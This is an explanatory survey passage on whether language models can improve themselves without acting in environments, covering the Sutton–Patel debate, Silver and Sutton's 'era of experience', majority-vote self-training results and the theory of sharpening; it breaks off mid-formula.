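# Whether Generative Models Can Improve Themselves Without Acting in Environments

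## What generating, acting and improving mean

A generative model is a trained system that represents a probability distribution over texts, images or other data and samples from it, usually in response to a prompt. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots. An agent is a system that repeatedly acts, observes what follows and chooses its next action based on what it observed. Examples include a program that uses a web browser to book a flight and a robot that learns to stack boxes. Researchers disagree about whether a generative model can make lasting improvements using its own outputs or has to act in an environment that responds to its actions.

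Developers train language models mostly on text that people wrote, and the supply is finite. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) reports that Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. It also cites an estimate that training will need all the human-written text on the web sometime between 2026 and 2032. A model that could make its own training material would get around that limit. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives a second motive for self-improvement: once a model is as good as the people who correct it, their corrections may no longer teach it much.

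Research on this subject has grown quickly, but its terms are not yet settled. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collect 1,250 papers, 74% of them posted in 2026, and complain that terms like "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" lump together quite different ambitions.

### Generating

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Its probability for a whole sequence is a product of probabilities for single tokens:

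p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences. It reduces the model's task to taking the text so far and giving every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as an opening word, "cat" 0.01 after "the", and "sat" 0.1 after "the cat". Then "the cat sat" has probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005. A decent model of English gives "sat cat the" a much lower probability.

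These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training changes. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each token in the training text adds to the loss according to how improbable the model had rated it. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Baptista and colleagues show that lowering this loss is equivalent to bringing the model's distribution closer to that of the training text, so the objective is to imitate that text. They also point out that pretraining never requires the model to generate anything, since every token that counts towards the loss comes from the data.

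Generation happens afterwards. The model computes its probabilities, a small program draws one token from them and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 shift it towards the less likely ones (*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, 2026). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to roughly 0.67 and 0.33. Because the draw is random, one model can give many different answers to the same question, and most methods of self-improvement rely on this variety.

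None of this changes the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights. The praise can still affect the rest of the conversation, because it is now part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, but the effect ends when that text is gone. Some systems do update their weights while people use them, which is called continual learning. Usually, though, the weights stay fixed after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that its developer trains, freezes, evaluates and releases, and whose users then work with the same weights for months.

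### Acting

An agent needs an environment, which here means anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations that the agent's own model does not determine. Examples include a chessboard with an opponent, a website, and a kitchen. In the usual formal description, the environment is in some state and moves to a new one when the agent takes an action. The agent then receives an observation of the new state, often with a reward, which is a number that grades how well things are going. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

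Reinforcement learning is training that makes outputs with higher reward more likely. The system tries something, receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that whatever earned more becomes more probable next time. Nobody has to supply the right answer, only a grade for the answers the system tried. This has an awkward side, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe as circularity: a system that always repeats its best move so far covers only a small part of the possibilities and settles for a merely local best, so it also has to explore. For language models the objective usually has two parts, an expected reward to maximise and a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with:

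maximise E[r(x)] − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Here r(x) is the reward for a text x that the new model generated, E is the average over such texts, KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Computing that average requires samples from the model being trained, so the model's own outputs enter its training. Baptista and colleagues highlight this difference from pretraining.

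The formalism of reinforcement learning can blur the distinction between generating and acting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model writing an ordinary reply as an agent: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and a reward arrives when the reply is complete. This description is mathematically sound, and it is what lets reinforcement learning apply to text. But the "environment" only adds each new token to the end of the old text, with probability 1, as *Agent-R1* (2025) specifies, so it returns nothing the model did not write. When the model works over several turns with something outside it, the environment can return new information. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model writes a command token by token, the environment executes the completed command, and the next state depends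 on what the command did.

The same network can serve as a generator or an agent with no change to its weights. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, which is ordinary code that builds prompts, carries out the model's commands, feeds the results back as text and keeps any memory. van Duijn and colleagues write, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". Chen and colleagues write, "A bare model invoked once is not an agent". There is dispute over how much the distinction matters, since a few hundred lines of code are enough to turn a generator into an agent.

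### Three things called improvement

When someone asks a chatbot for a summary, asks it to find fault with the summary, and gets a better one, the improvement is within a session. Training that makes the model write better summaries for everyone from then on produces a lasting gain. If the system also gets better at producing such gains, so that its next round of training achieves more than the last, its ability to improve has itself improved.

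Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, have a notation that keeps these apart:

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, k counts the rounds, and I is the improver, the machinery that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. When the chatbot revises its summary, X is the summary. When a developer retrains the model, X is the model. In the third case, X is the improver itself. Liu and colleagues insist that the important question is which object changes. A revised answer does not count as a lasting gain merely because somebody saved the file or because a good outside tool prompted the revision. It can become one if a developer includes it in the next round of training, and many methods work this way.

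A system can make lasting gains without changing the model's weights if its harness stores notes, reusable code or better instructions. Chen and colleagues sort improvements by how long they last: a revised output is lost when the episode ends, some weight updates last for a session, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

Self-improvement is a lasting gain on an independent measure, produced by training or changes that the system supplies wholly or in part. The measure has to be independent because a system that grades its own work can raise its grades without doing better work. The definition includes "in part" because hardly anyone in the field uses "self-improvement" to mean improvement in total isolation. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that "self" allows for teacher models, verifiers and automatic evaluators, as long as the loop runs without continuing human correction.

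Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. Repeated gains are easy to mistake for it, because a model that improves ten rounds in a row may owe every gain to one fixed training recipe that people wrote. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that is based on this distinction. Weak recursive self-improvement optimises within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns, while the strong form improves the capacity to improve. In July 2026, the paper concluded that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong form.

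### Who supplies what

Any self-improvement loop needs somebody or something to set tasks, produce candidate answers, judge them, and decide when to retrain and on what. Writers who call a system self-improving often mean that it does just one or two of these things. For example, a developer can give a model a fixed set of exam questions and let it answer and mark them. In Absolute Zero, a system described by Liu and colleagues, the model writes its own tasks, but they are verified by running code.

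The decision to retrain is the last one people give up. Nearly all the papers Chen and colleagues surveyed concern loops in which an automatic signal drives the training while humans audit the results and control what gets released. They also cite Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, but that choosing which problems matter remained a bottleneck.

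Whether a model can improve without acting depends mostly on how its outputs are judged and on what other feedback comes from outside. From here on, a closed loop is a training loop in which the model supplies both the candidate outputs and the judgements on them, with no external check. An external check is a judgement that the model cannot alter by changing its own assessment, such as a proof checker's verdict, a program's output or a measurement. This definition of a closed loop is stricter than some in the literature. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews it, so they would include a loop that relies on a proof checker, which this definition excludes.

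That gives four cases, which differ in how much can come in from outside while the loop runs. To see the difference, suppose a model writes ten programs to find the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the list is sorted, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries, so the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5. Six of the programs sort the list and return the entry just past the halfway point, which is correct for lists of odd length but gives 3 for the list above. The other four correctly average the two middle values when the list has even length, and are right for all lists.

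**Closed loop.** The model judges its ten programs itself. If it keeps the answer that most of the programs give, 3 wins by six to four, and training on the winners makes the mistake more common. If it instead reviews each program in turn, it may well catch the error in the even-length case, because the definition of the median appeared many times in its pretraining data. Training would then favour the four correct programs, and the model would make the mistake less often. This gain would require no new information from outside, because the model had already learned the definition but was not applying it reliably. If the review also misses the even-length case, nothing else in the loop can reveal the error. The loop is closed because only the model judges the programs, even though a person wrote the training code and may have supplied the problem.

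**Fixed external check.** A programmer has written two tests in advance: the list 3, 1, 2 must give 2, and the list 1, 2, 3, 4 must give 2.5. An interpreter, the software that runs code, tries all ten programs against them. Six fail and four pass, whatever the model thinks of them. van Duijn and colleagues describe the usual way to train on such verdicts, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a correct answer earns a positive reward and any other answer earns zero. What has come in is thin: one pass or fail for each program, ten bits at most. Behind those bits, though, stands the programmer's knowledge of what a median is, and the check is no better than that knowledge. Had the programmer written only the first test, all ten programs would have passed. (Whether an interpreter used like this is already an environment is a matter of dispute.)

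**Simulated environment.** The model works as an agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where engineers have put a mock-up of a delivery company's records. Its task is to report the median delivery time. The agent can run its function on any list, read the error messages, open the records and rewrite the code. It tries an empty list, and the program crashes. It opens a table and finds blank entries, which the engineers included because real tables have them. The agent receives much more information than a pass or a fail, and that information depends on what it chooses to try. But it can find only what the engineers built into the mock-up or what follows from it. If they assumed that every depot records times in minutes, the agent won't find a depot that records them differently.

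In a live environment, the function runs in the real company's reporting system. One depot turns out to log its times in hours, and a handheld scanner writes −1 whenever it loses its signal. The code computes the median correctly, but the result is useless, as a manager soon points out. No test or mock-up included these facts because nobody who wrote one knew them. The agent learns them only after the wrong figure has gone into a report, and it cannot go back and try again as it could in the sandbox.

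The order ranks systems by their access to outside information, which does not determine whether they improve. Acting brings in information and training makes it last, but an engineer can build a system that does either without the other. An agent with frozen weights can spend months in the live environment, receive the scanner's −1 every day, and end no better than it began, unless a developer trains it on what happened or its harness saves notes. A closed loop can retrain every hour without getting any outside information.

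### Four positions

One view is that lasting improvement requires experience, meaning that a system must act in a world and learn from consequences its own model did not generate. A second view is that a trained model already has more ability than its ordinary answers show, and that training it on its own better outputs can bring that ability out. A third, more ambitious view is that a closed system can keep improving as long as it sets itself harder tasks as it becomes more able. The last view is that the contrast between generating and acting is mistaken, because any sufficiently good generator can become an agent as soon as somebody runs it as one.

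## The view that improvement requires experience of a world

The best-known defenders of this view are Richard Sutton, David Silver and Khurram Javed, who think that no collection of human writing can replace experience. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, and Silver and Javed are his former students. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind until he left to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Sutton and Javed have founded another company, Oak Lab.

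### No goal, no ground truth

Sutton made the central argument long before large language models existed. In *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he proposed that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. He was criticising hand-built databases, which stored statements like "birds have wings" but had no way to check them. In a note from the day before, Sutton (2001) gave the example of a program that recognises chairs by sight, which needs people to tell it when it is wrong, whereas a robot that can try to sit down can measure for itself whether the sitting worked.

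The version aimed at language models dates from 2025, when Sutton argued it out with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. An output is right or wrong only in relation to a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward.
2. A language model has no goal. Predicting the next token does not count as one, because it changes nothing in the world.
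3. So nothing the model says is the right thing to say. There is no ground truth, meaning no correct answer or actual outcome to score it against.
4. A learner can correct itself only against ground truth, so nothing that happens to the model in ordinary use can correct it.

Sutton extends this argument to pretraining, which many researchers see as a source of prior knowledge that later training can refine. He says a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so there can't be a prior if there is no truth to hold beliefs about.

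The argument is strongest for a chatbot after release, when its weights are fixed and it gets no feedback on whether its answer helped the user. The argument is weaker for training, because a model rewarded for each correct proof has a goal in the sense Sutton requires, even if its developer chose that goal. The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accuses Sutton of essentialism on such grounds, saying he claims language models can never do one thing because they can't do another, when they often do both.

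The first premise is also stronger than Sutton needs. In the same conversation he gives a simpler source of ground truth that involves no reward, which is to predict what will happen and then see what does. A system could learn a great deal this way without having any goal. The dispute is then about whether a language model makes predictions of that kind.

### Predicting people and predicting events

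Sutton says that language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say", but not to predict what will happen. Suppose someone asks a model what a sealed glass bottle full of water will do in a freezer. The model answers that the bottle will crack, because people have often written that such bottles do. If this particular bottle survives, the model does not adjust to the unexpected result, so in Sutton's terms it cannot be surprised.

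Patel objected that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to reply and get a prediction. Sutton granted that the model would answer well, but said it would not change if the user's reply differed from the prediction. Patel then pointed out that in next-token prediction, a model guesses what comes next and updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to what it says.

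On pretraining, Patel has the better of this exchange. Lowering the cross-entropy loss is a way of updating on surprise. Nor is the next token always something the model "should say". In the transcript of a conversation it may be the other person's reply, and in a laboratory record it may be the reading on the instrument. In such places the text records what the world returned to somebody. But that somebody was never the model, which did not choose what to try and could not follow up an odd result with a second attempt. (Whether records of other people's actions can teach a system what its own would cause is a separate question.)

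In a later essay, Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, went further and described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The mathematics mostly bears this out. Suppose the model guesses a token and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the real next token x\*, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then p(x\*), the probability it gave to the real token. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction that raises this fastest, which is the gradient, written ∇:

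∇p(x\*) = p(x\*) · ∇log p(x\*)

The last factor, ∇log p(x\*), is the step that pretraining takes to lower its loss on that token. At any one token, both methods therefore change the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the change. If the model gave the real token a probability of 0.01, pretraining's change is a hundred times larger. The equation leaves out what happens after the guess. In pretraining, the following token comes from the training text whatever the model guessed, so the guess has no consequences, which are what Sutton means by experience.

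### Imitation as a starting point

Patel accepts that pretraining teaches a model what people say. Patel's more important reply is that this obviously helps the model start learning from ground truth. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole working applications, and Patel argues that they could not have done this without pretraining the models first.

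A model can't learn from a reward until it earns it at least occasionally. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and an untrained model picks the right step one time in ten. It will find the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If imitation has raised its chance at each step to 0.8, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. This also answers Sutton's corollary. Once a developer sets a goal, a prior can be right or wrong about how to reach it, and the pretrained weights turn out to contain good guesses.

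Sutton answers this with history. He told Patel that there is no reason starting with human knowledge has to be bad, but that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to that knowledge and neglect the methods that scale. He has in mind the history in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which found that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation beat all others by a large margin. This is a fairly weak argument against pretraining. Sutton admitted to Patel that he was speculating about the psychology, and later in the interview that a pattern from one 70-year period need not hold for the next. Patel points to AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it played itself and was already superhuman, although AlphaZero played better without human games.

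They also disagree about how children learn. Patel thinks they learn largely by imitation, and cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agrees with Henrich but considers imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argued that nobody can show a child which muscles to twitch. Javed added that copying Sutton's exact tongue and throat movements for the word "Paris" would produce some other sound, because no two bodies are the same. This is a good argument about robots, which also have bodies, but it does not apply to language models, because they act only by producing tokens and their training text contains the exact tokens a person produced.

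Patel also concedes a good deal to Sutton. A reward at the end of an episode carries about one bit of information, though the episode may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Animals learn from everything they see along the way, and Sutton's proposed agent would too. It would use all of its observations, with reward as a small part, to learn what its actions lead to. Patel knows of no equally good method for language models, and reports hearing from researchers that the obvious one, training the model on every token it observes, does not work well.

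### The ceiling of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the closest thing this position has to a manifesto, Silver and Sutton argue that imitation can make a system competent at most of what people do but probably cannot make it better than people at many important things. The best human data is running out, and it does not contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. New data must therefore come from a source that improves as the system does. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data would not be enough, because the system would outgrow it. Silver and Sutton propose using experience, which they define as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment.

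They expect agents that learn from experience to operate in a long stream of actions and observations, whereas today's chatbots have short conversations and carry little or nothing over from one to the next. A health assistant connected to someone's watch, for example, could follow that person's sleep for months and learn which of its suggestions helped. The agent's actions would also be grounded, meaning that they would affect the environment directly. It would run code, point a telescope or move a robotic arm, as well as exchange text with a user.

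The most important change is to rewards. Suppose a system writes cake recipes. If an expert scores each recipe just by reading it, the system can never find a cake that is better than the expert expects. Silver and Sutton call such a score a prejudgement. If somebody bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, the reward is grounded, because it measures the recipe's result. Both scores come from people, and Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites.

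People would still choose the goals. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the mixture could change over time based on the user's satisfaction.

Silver and Sutton argue that a model can't get past the ceiling by thinking harder about what it has already read. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments, and without that contact with the world, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Silver gives a simpler example in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026): a language model released into a society that believed in a flat Earth would go on believing the Earth was flat, even if it kept improving its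 own code.

The flat Earth is an awkward example for Silver because a society that believes in it can still record that ships disappear hull first, or that noon shadows are longer in the north. A good enough reasoner might work out from those records that the Earth is round. Silver's conclusion is safe only where the records lack the decisive observation, so that someone or something still has to make it.

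However, making observations can be slow and expensive. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel discussion between Silver and two particle physicists. One of them, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, works at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a person controls the magnets that keep the protons on course. A system could in principle learn that job by trial and error, but a single error would melt the beam pipe. The other, Kyle Cranmer, observed that reinforcement learning works well where experiments are fast and cost almost nothing, as in Go. Silver agreed that it belongs where mistakes are small. Silver and Sutton also note that drug trials can't be sped up, which may naturally slow self-improvement. The view's boldest claims concern the physical world, but most of its successes come from games, code and formal proofs, where experience is much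 easier to gather.

### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton think it is impossible in principle to do all the observing first, train a model on the results and then stop. Their big world hypothesis, as Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarised it for a talk by Javed, is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to act in it. More data would not help, because the agent lacks the capacity to hold it.

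Sutton's main reason is that the world contains other agents. If two systems have the same amount of memory, a complete model of one would generally take up all of the other's memory. An agent therefore has to use approximations, and the best approximation depends on its situation. Sutton used the example of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning what their particular clients like, which nobody could have taught them in advance.

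Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, formalised this idea mathematically. They treat the agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. However large the agent grows, the world around it is larger. They define interactivity, which is high when an agent's behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning is always suboptimal by this standard. In practice, they measure how much continued learning reduces an agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that has stopped learning.

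That result is less surprising than it sounds because the measure directly rewards continued learning. It does not show that a frozen model will do badly at any particular task. The experiments also found a problem for the programme, which is that deep nonlinear networks, including today's language models, had difficulty sustaining interactivity. Deep linear networks, which are much simpler, did better as they grew.

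The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the opposite possibility. According to the platonic representation hypothesis, capable models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If so, learned simulators might converge on whatever process generates the world, and an agent trained inside one would be able to handle the real world immediately. But simulators might capture general laws without capturing particular facts. A perfect understanding of physics would not be enough to predict what Sutton's clients like. A frozen model could use a file of notes about the clients, though how much of a working life such notes can cover is an open question.

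### Who decides which synthetic data are good

Sutton and Javed's 2026 argument against synthetic data also rests on the hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's interviewers, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, asked whether developers could use such data to get past the limits of internet data. Sutton called it "a big mistake". He said that a program that generates data is small, so it describes a small world and will get the real one wrong. It will leave out the wear in a robot's motors or the thoughts of another person.

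Javed objected that synthetic data depend on human expertise. It is easy to write a program whose output would make a model worse, so somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good, and at present people do. He asked the interviewers to imagine a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. The drone could learn this in flight by chirping, predicting the echo, moving and comparing its prediction with what it hears. To teach it from synthetic data, a developer would first have to find an expert who knew what data to generate. Javed said that even data covering 50 different universes would not be enough unless humans had figured the task out first.

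This goes too far. The expert needs to know how sound behaves, for example that an echo from a wall two metres away returns after about 12 milliseconds, but the drone can learn inside the simulator how to fly by echoes. Huang gave the real example of newer self-driving car companies, which do much of their training in simulation and then adjust for real roads. Javed replied that teams of engineers had built those simulators, found where they differed from real roads and fixed them. People were still using the real world to correct the system, and Javed asked why the agent could not make the repairs itself. He thinks agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves".

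Huang also suggested using the loss curve to judge which data are good, by training a model on each set and keeping the set that gives the better model. But this ranks data only by performance on a test that somebody has to choose, and a test made up of Olympiad problems won't measure the data's value to a drone. Javed asked who would generate the data if every engineer at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. For some tasks, Absolute Zero could now continue without them for a while, because it writes its own tasks and verifies them by running code, but a code interpreter can't check whether a drone is about to hit a curtain.

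The same question is awkward for Silver, because somebody has to build the world in which the agent learns and decide what goes into it. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (2026), which Huang and Lin wrote as investors in the company, describes an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it".

### Mathematics, and what the view denies

When Patel asked why the success of reinforcement learning in mathematics could not spread to other fields, Sutton replied that "the math problems are different". A system doing mathematics has the goal of finding a proof and can calculate what follows from each step. The consequences of an action in the physical world can't be calculated from axioms, so a system has to learn them. Sutton made the point more generally to Sequoia Capital in 2026, saying that in Go and mathematics we already know the model, because we know what each move does. The hard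 part is to learn the model and then plan with it. Sutton said the field had no examples of this, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. MuZero, a DeepMind program that Silver worked on, seems to be one, since it learned a model of Atari games and planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the system had discovered for itself.

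The concession is a large one, and Sutton had made it before. *Self Verification, The Key to AI* credits the chess computer Deep Blue with verifying its own moves, by searching through the positions they led to. It needed no contact with anything outside. By Sutton's own account, then, computation can do the work of experience wherever the rules are complete and known. (Silver and Sutton nevertheless present AlphaProof, which learned by working with a formal proof checker, as an early success of experience.)

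On this view, a model that learns only from a fixed record, however large, will not get far beyond human knowledge of the physical and social world, or stay right about the part of the world it deals with. Sutton and Javed do not object to prior knowledge. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed was happy for developers to do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model goes on learning afterwards. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is stricter. Huang and Lin describe its programme as "No pre-training. No imitation." Patel's evidence that pretraining makes reinforcement learning possible is therefore a much bigger problem for Ineffable Intelligence than for Oak Lab.

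Some language models already meet part of Javed's condition. The coding tool Cursor has updated the weights of its autocomplete model using data from its users, and Javed accepts this as continual learning. He considers it inefficient because each update uses a large batch of data from many users, so one person trying to teach the model something specific has to compete with all the others. Updating on a single example tends to destroy what the network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes the right algorithms can prevent it, but Javed doubts that anyone could add them to an existing model and expects to have to train a new one from scratch.

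## The view that a model can improve by drawing out what it already contains

Many researchers think a language model can improve by training on its own better answers, much as a student who checks an exam paper before handing it in often gets a better mark without learning new facts. They accept Silver and Sutton's point that a closed loop brings in no new observations, and they expect the gains to run out.

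### Training on the majority answer

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), by Jiaxin Huang, Shixiang Gu and colleagues, was an early demonstration. The researchers gave PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, sets of questions without the answers, and the model wrote 32 worked solutions to each question. One question was what a family pays for a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses with a 20% tip. In the example printed in the paper, two solutions give the correct answer, $108, and a third leaves out the appetiser and gives $96. A program kept every solution that ended in the most common answer, without checking whether that answer was correct, and discarded the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the remaining solutions.

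They tested the model before and after training, both on single answers and on votes among 32 answers (accuracy in per cent):

| Test | Single answer, before | Single answer, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA (commonsense questions) | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
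| ANLI-A3 (whether one text follows from another) | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

After training, a single answer on GSM8K was almost as accurate as a vote among 32 answers had been before. Training had moved most of the benefit of the vote into the weights. Voting also became more accurate, which is harder to explain, because a vote can only return the answer the model already gives most often.

Accuracy also rose on six tests whose questions were not in the training set. However, people had supplied the training questions and a few worked examples. When the model wrote its own questions, starting from ten real ones, its single-answer score on GSM8K rose only to 66.2%.

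### When the majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability p, independently each time. If it answers N times, and N is odd, the chance of a correct majority is a sum that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets out:

P(correct majority) = Σₖ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from (N + 1)/2 to N

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N answers are right. With 11 answers and p = 0.6, the terms for six or more right answers add up to about 0.75, so a model that is right 60% of the time produces a correct majority about 75% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct about 25% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. More answers widen the gap between the two cases. With 101 answers, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

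Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers strengthens whichever answer wins. Suppose the vote is large enough to always return the more probable of two answers, and each round of training doubles that answer's odds. A model that starts out right 60% of the time is right 75% of the time after one round and 86% after two. A model that starts at 40% falls to 25% and then 14%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular false answer earns the reward and so gains a larger share of the vote each round.

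Most questions have more than two possible answers, which helps voting because mistakes tend to scatter across the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer is then the most common one, and it wins outright in about 73% of votes among 11 attempts. Mistakes that many attempts share, such as forgetting the appetiser, are more dangerous, and making more attempts doesn't help with them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes such a case, where the model's most probable answer is wrong, from one where the sample is too small to show which answer is most probable.

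Jiaxin Huang and colleagues found that the more of the 32 solutions agreed on an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. They kept every solution that gave the most common answer, so a right answer with 28 votes added 28 texts to the training set, while a wrong answer with 10 votes added only 10.

The account so far treats each question separately, so it cannot explain why the vote itself improved. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that all the questions share one set of weights. At each step, the training algorithm adds up the changes computed from a batch of questions and applies the total. Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little damage, even to its own question, if the rest of the batch moves the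 weights in a good direction.

How fast the total error grows depends on whether the mistakes have anything in common. If they are unrelated, it grows with the square root of the number of questions. The changes that good solutions share grow in direct proportion to the number of questions, so going from 64 questions to 256 doubles the total error and quadruples the useful signal.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct labels in two ways and measured how well the resulting update agreed with the original direction. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the agreement at about 1, but flipping 20% by a rule based on solution length cut it to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by that rule, the update pointed slightly away from the original direction.

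In one of their training runs, the only reward was for agreeing with the majority answer. Of 134 hard problems that the model did not train on, 66 began with a wrong majority answer. After 20 steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the samples would produce. So on any single question, a vote reinforces a wrong answer as readily as a correct one, but over many varied questions, training mostly reinforces what the solutions have in common. A widespread misconception therefore does more harm than a larger number of unrelated mistakes. The evidence from full training runs is still thin, because the runs were short and used a single model from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose models sometimes improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness.

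### The theory of sharpening

Voting is one way for a model to rate its own answers. Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed a theory that covers many others. They start with a self-reward, which is any score for a response that comes from the model alone. It could be the share of the vote, a mark the model gives when asked to grade the response, or the probability the model assigns to it. Sharpening is training that moves the model's probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward. Most of their theorems use the logarithm of the response's probability:

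r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete response, and π is the model before sharpening.

A model can need training to produce the response to which it already assigns the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses equally among three continuations, so each of those responses has a probability of 0.2. After B, it chooses one continuation 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so those responses have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04. The most probable response starts with B, but greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it starts with A and cannot produce that response.

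Computing the probability of an existing response is easy, but finding the most probable response, which may be hundreds of tokens long, is intractable in the worst case. Audrey Huang and colleagues propose that this asymmetry is one source of "hidden knowledge", meaning that the model can recognise some good responses that it rarely produces.

They analyse two ways of bringing these responses out. In best-of-N fine-tuning, the model writes N responses to each prompt, a program keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and the model trains on those. The alternative is reinforcement learning, with the self-reward in place of an outside reward and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new model's probabilities are

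π\*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r(y | x)/β) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

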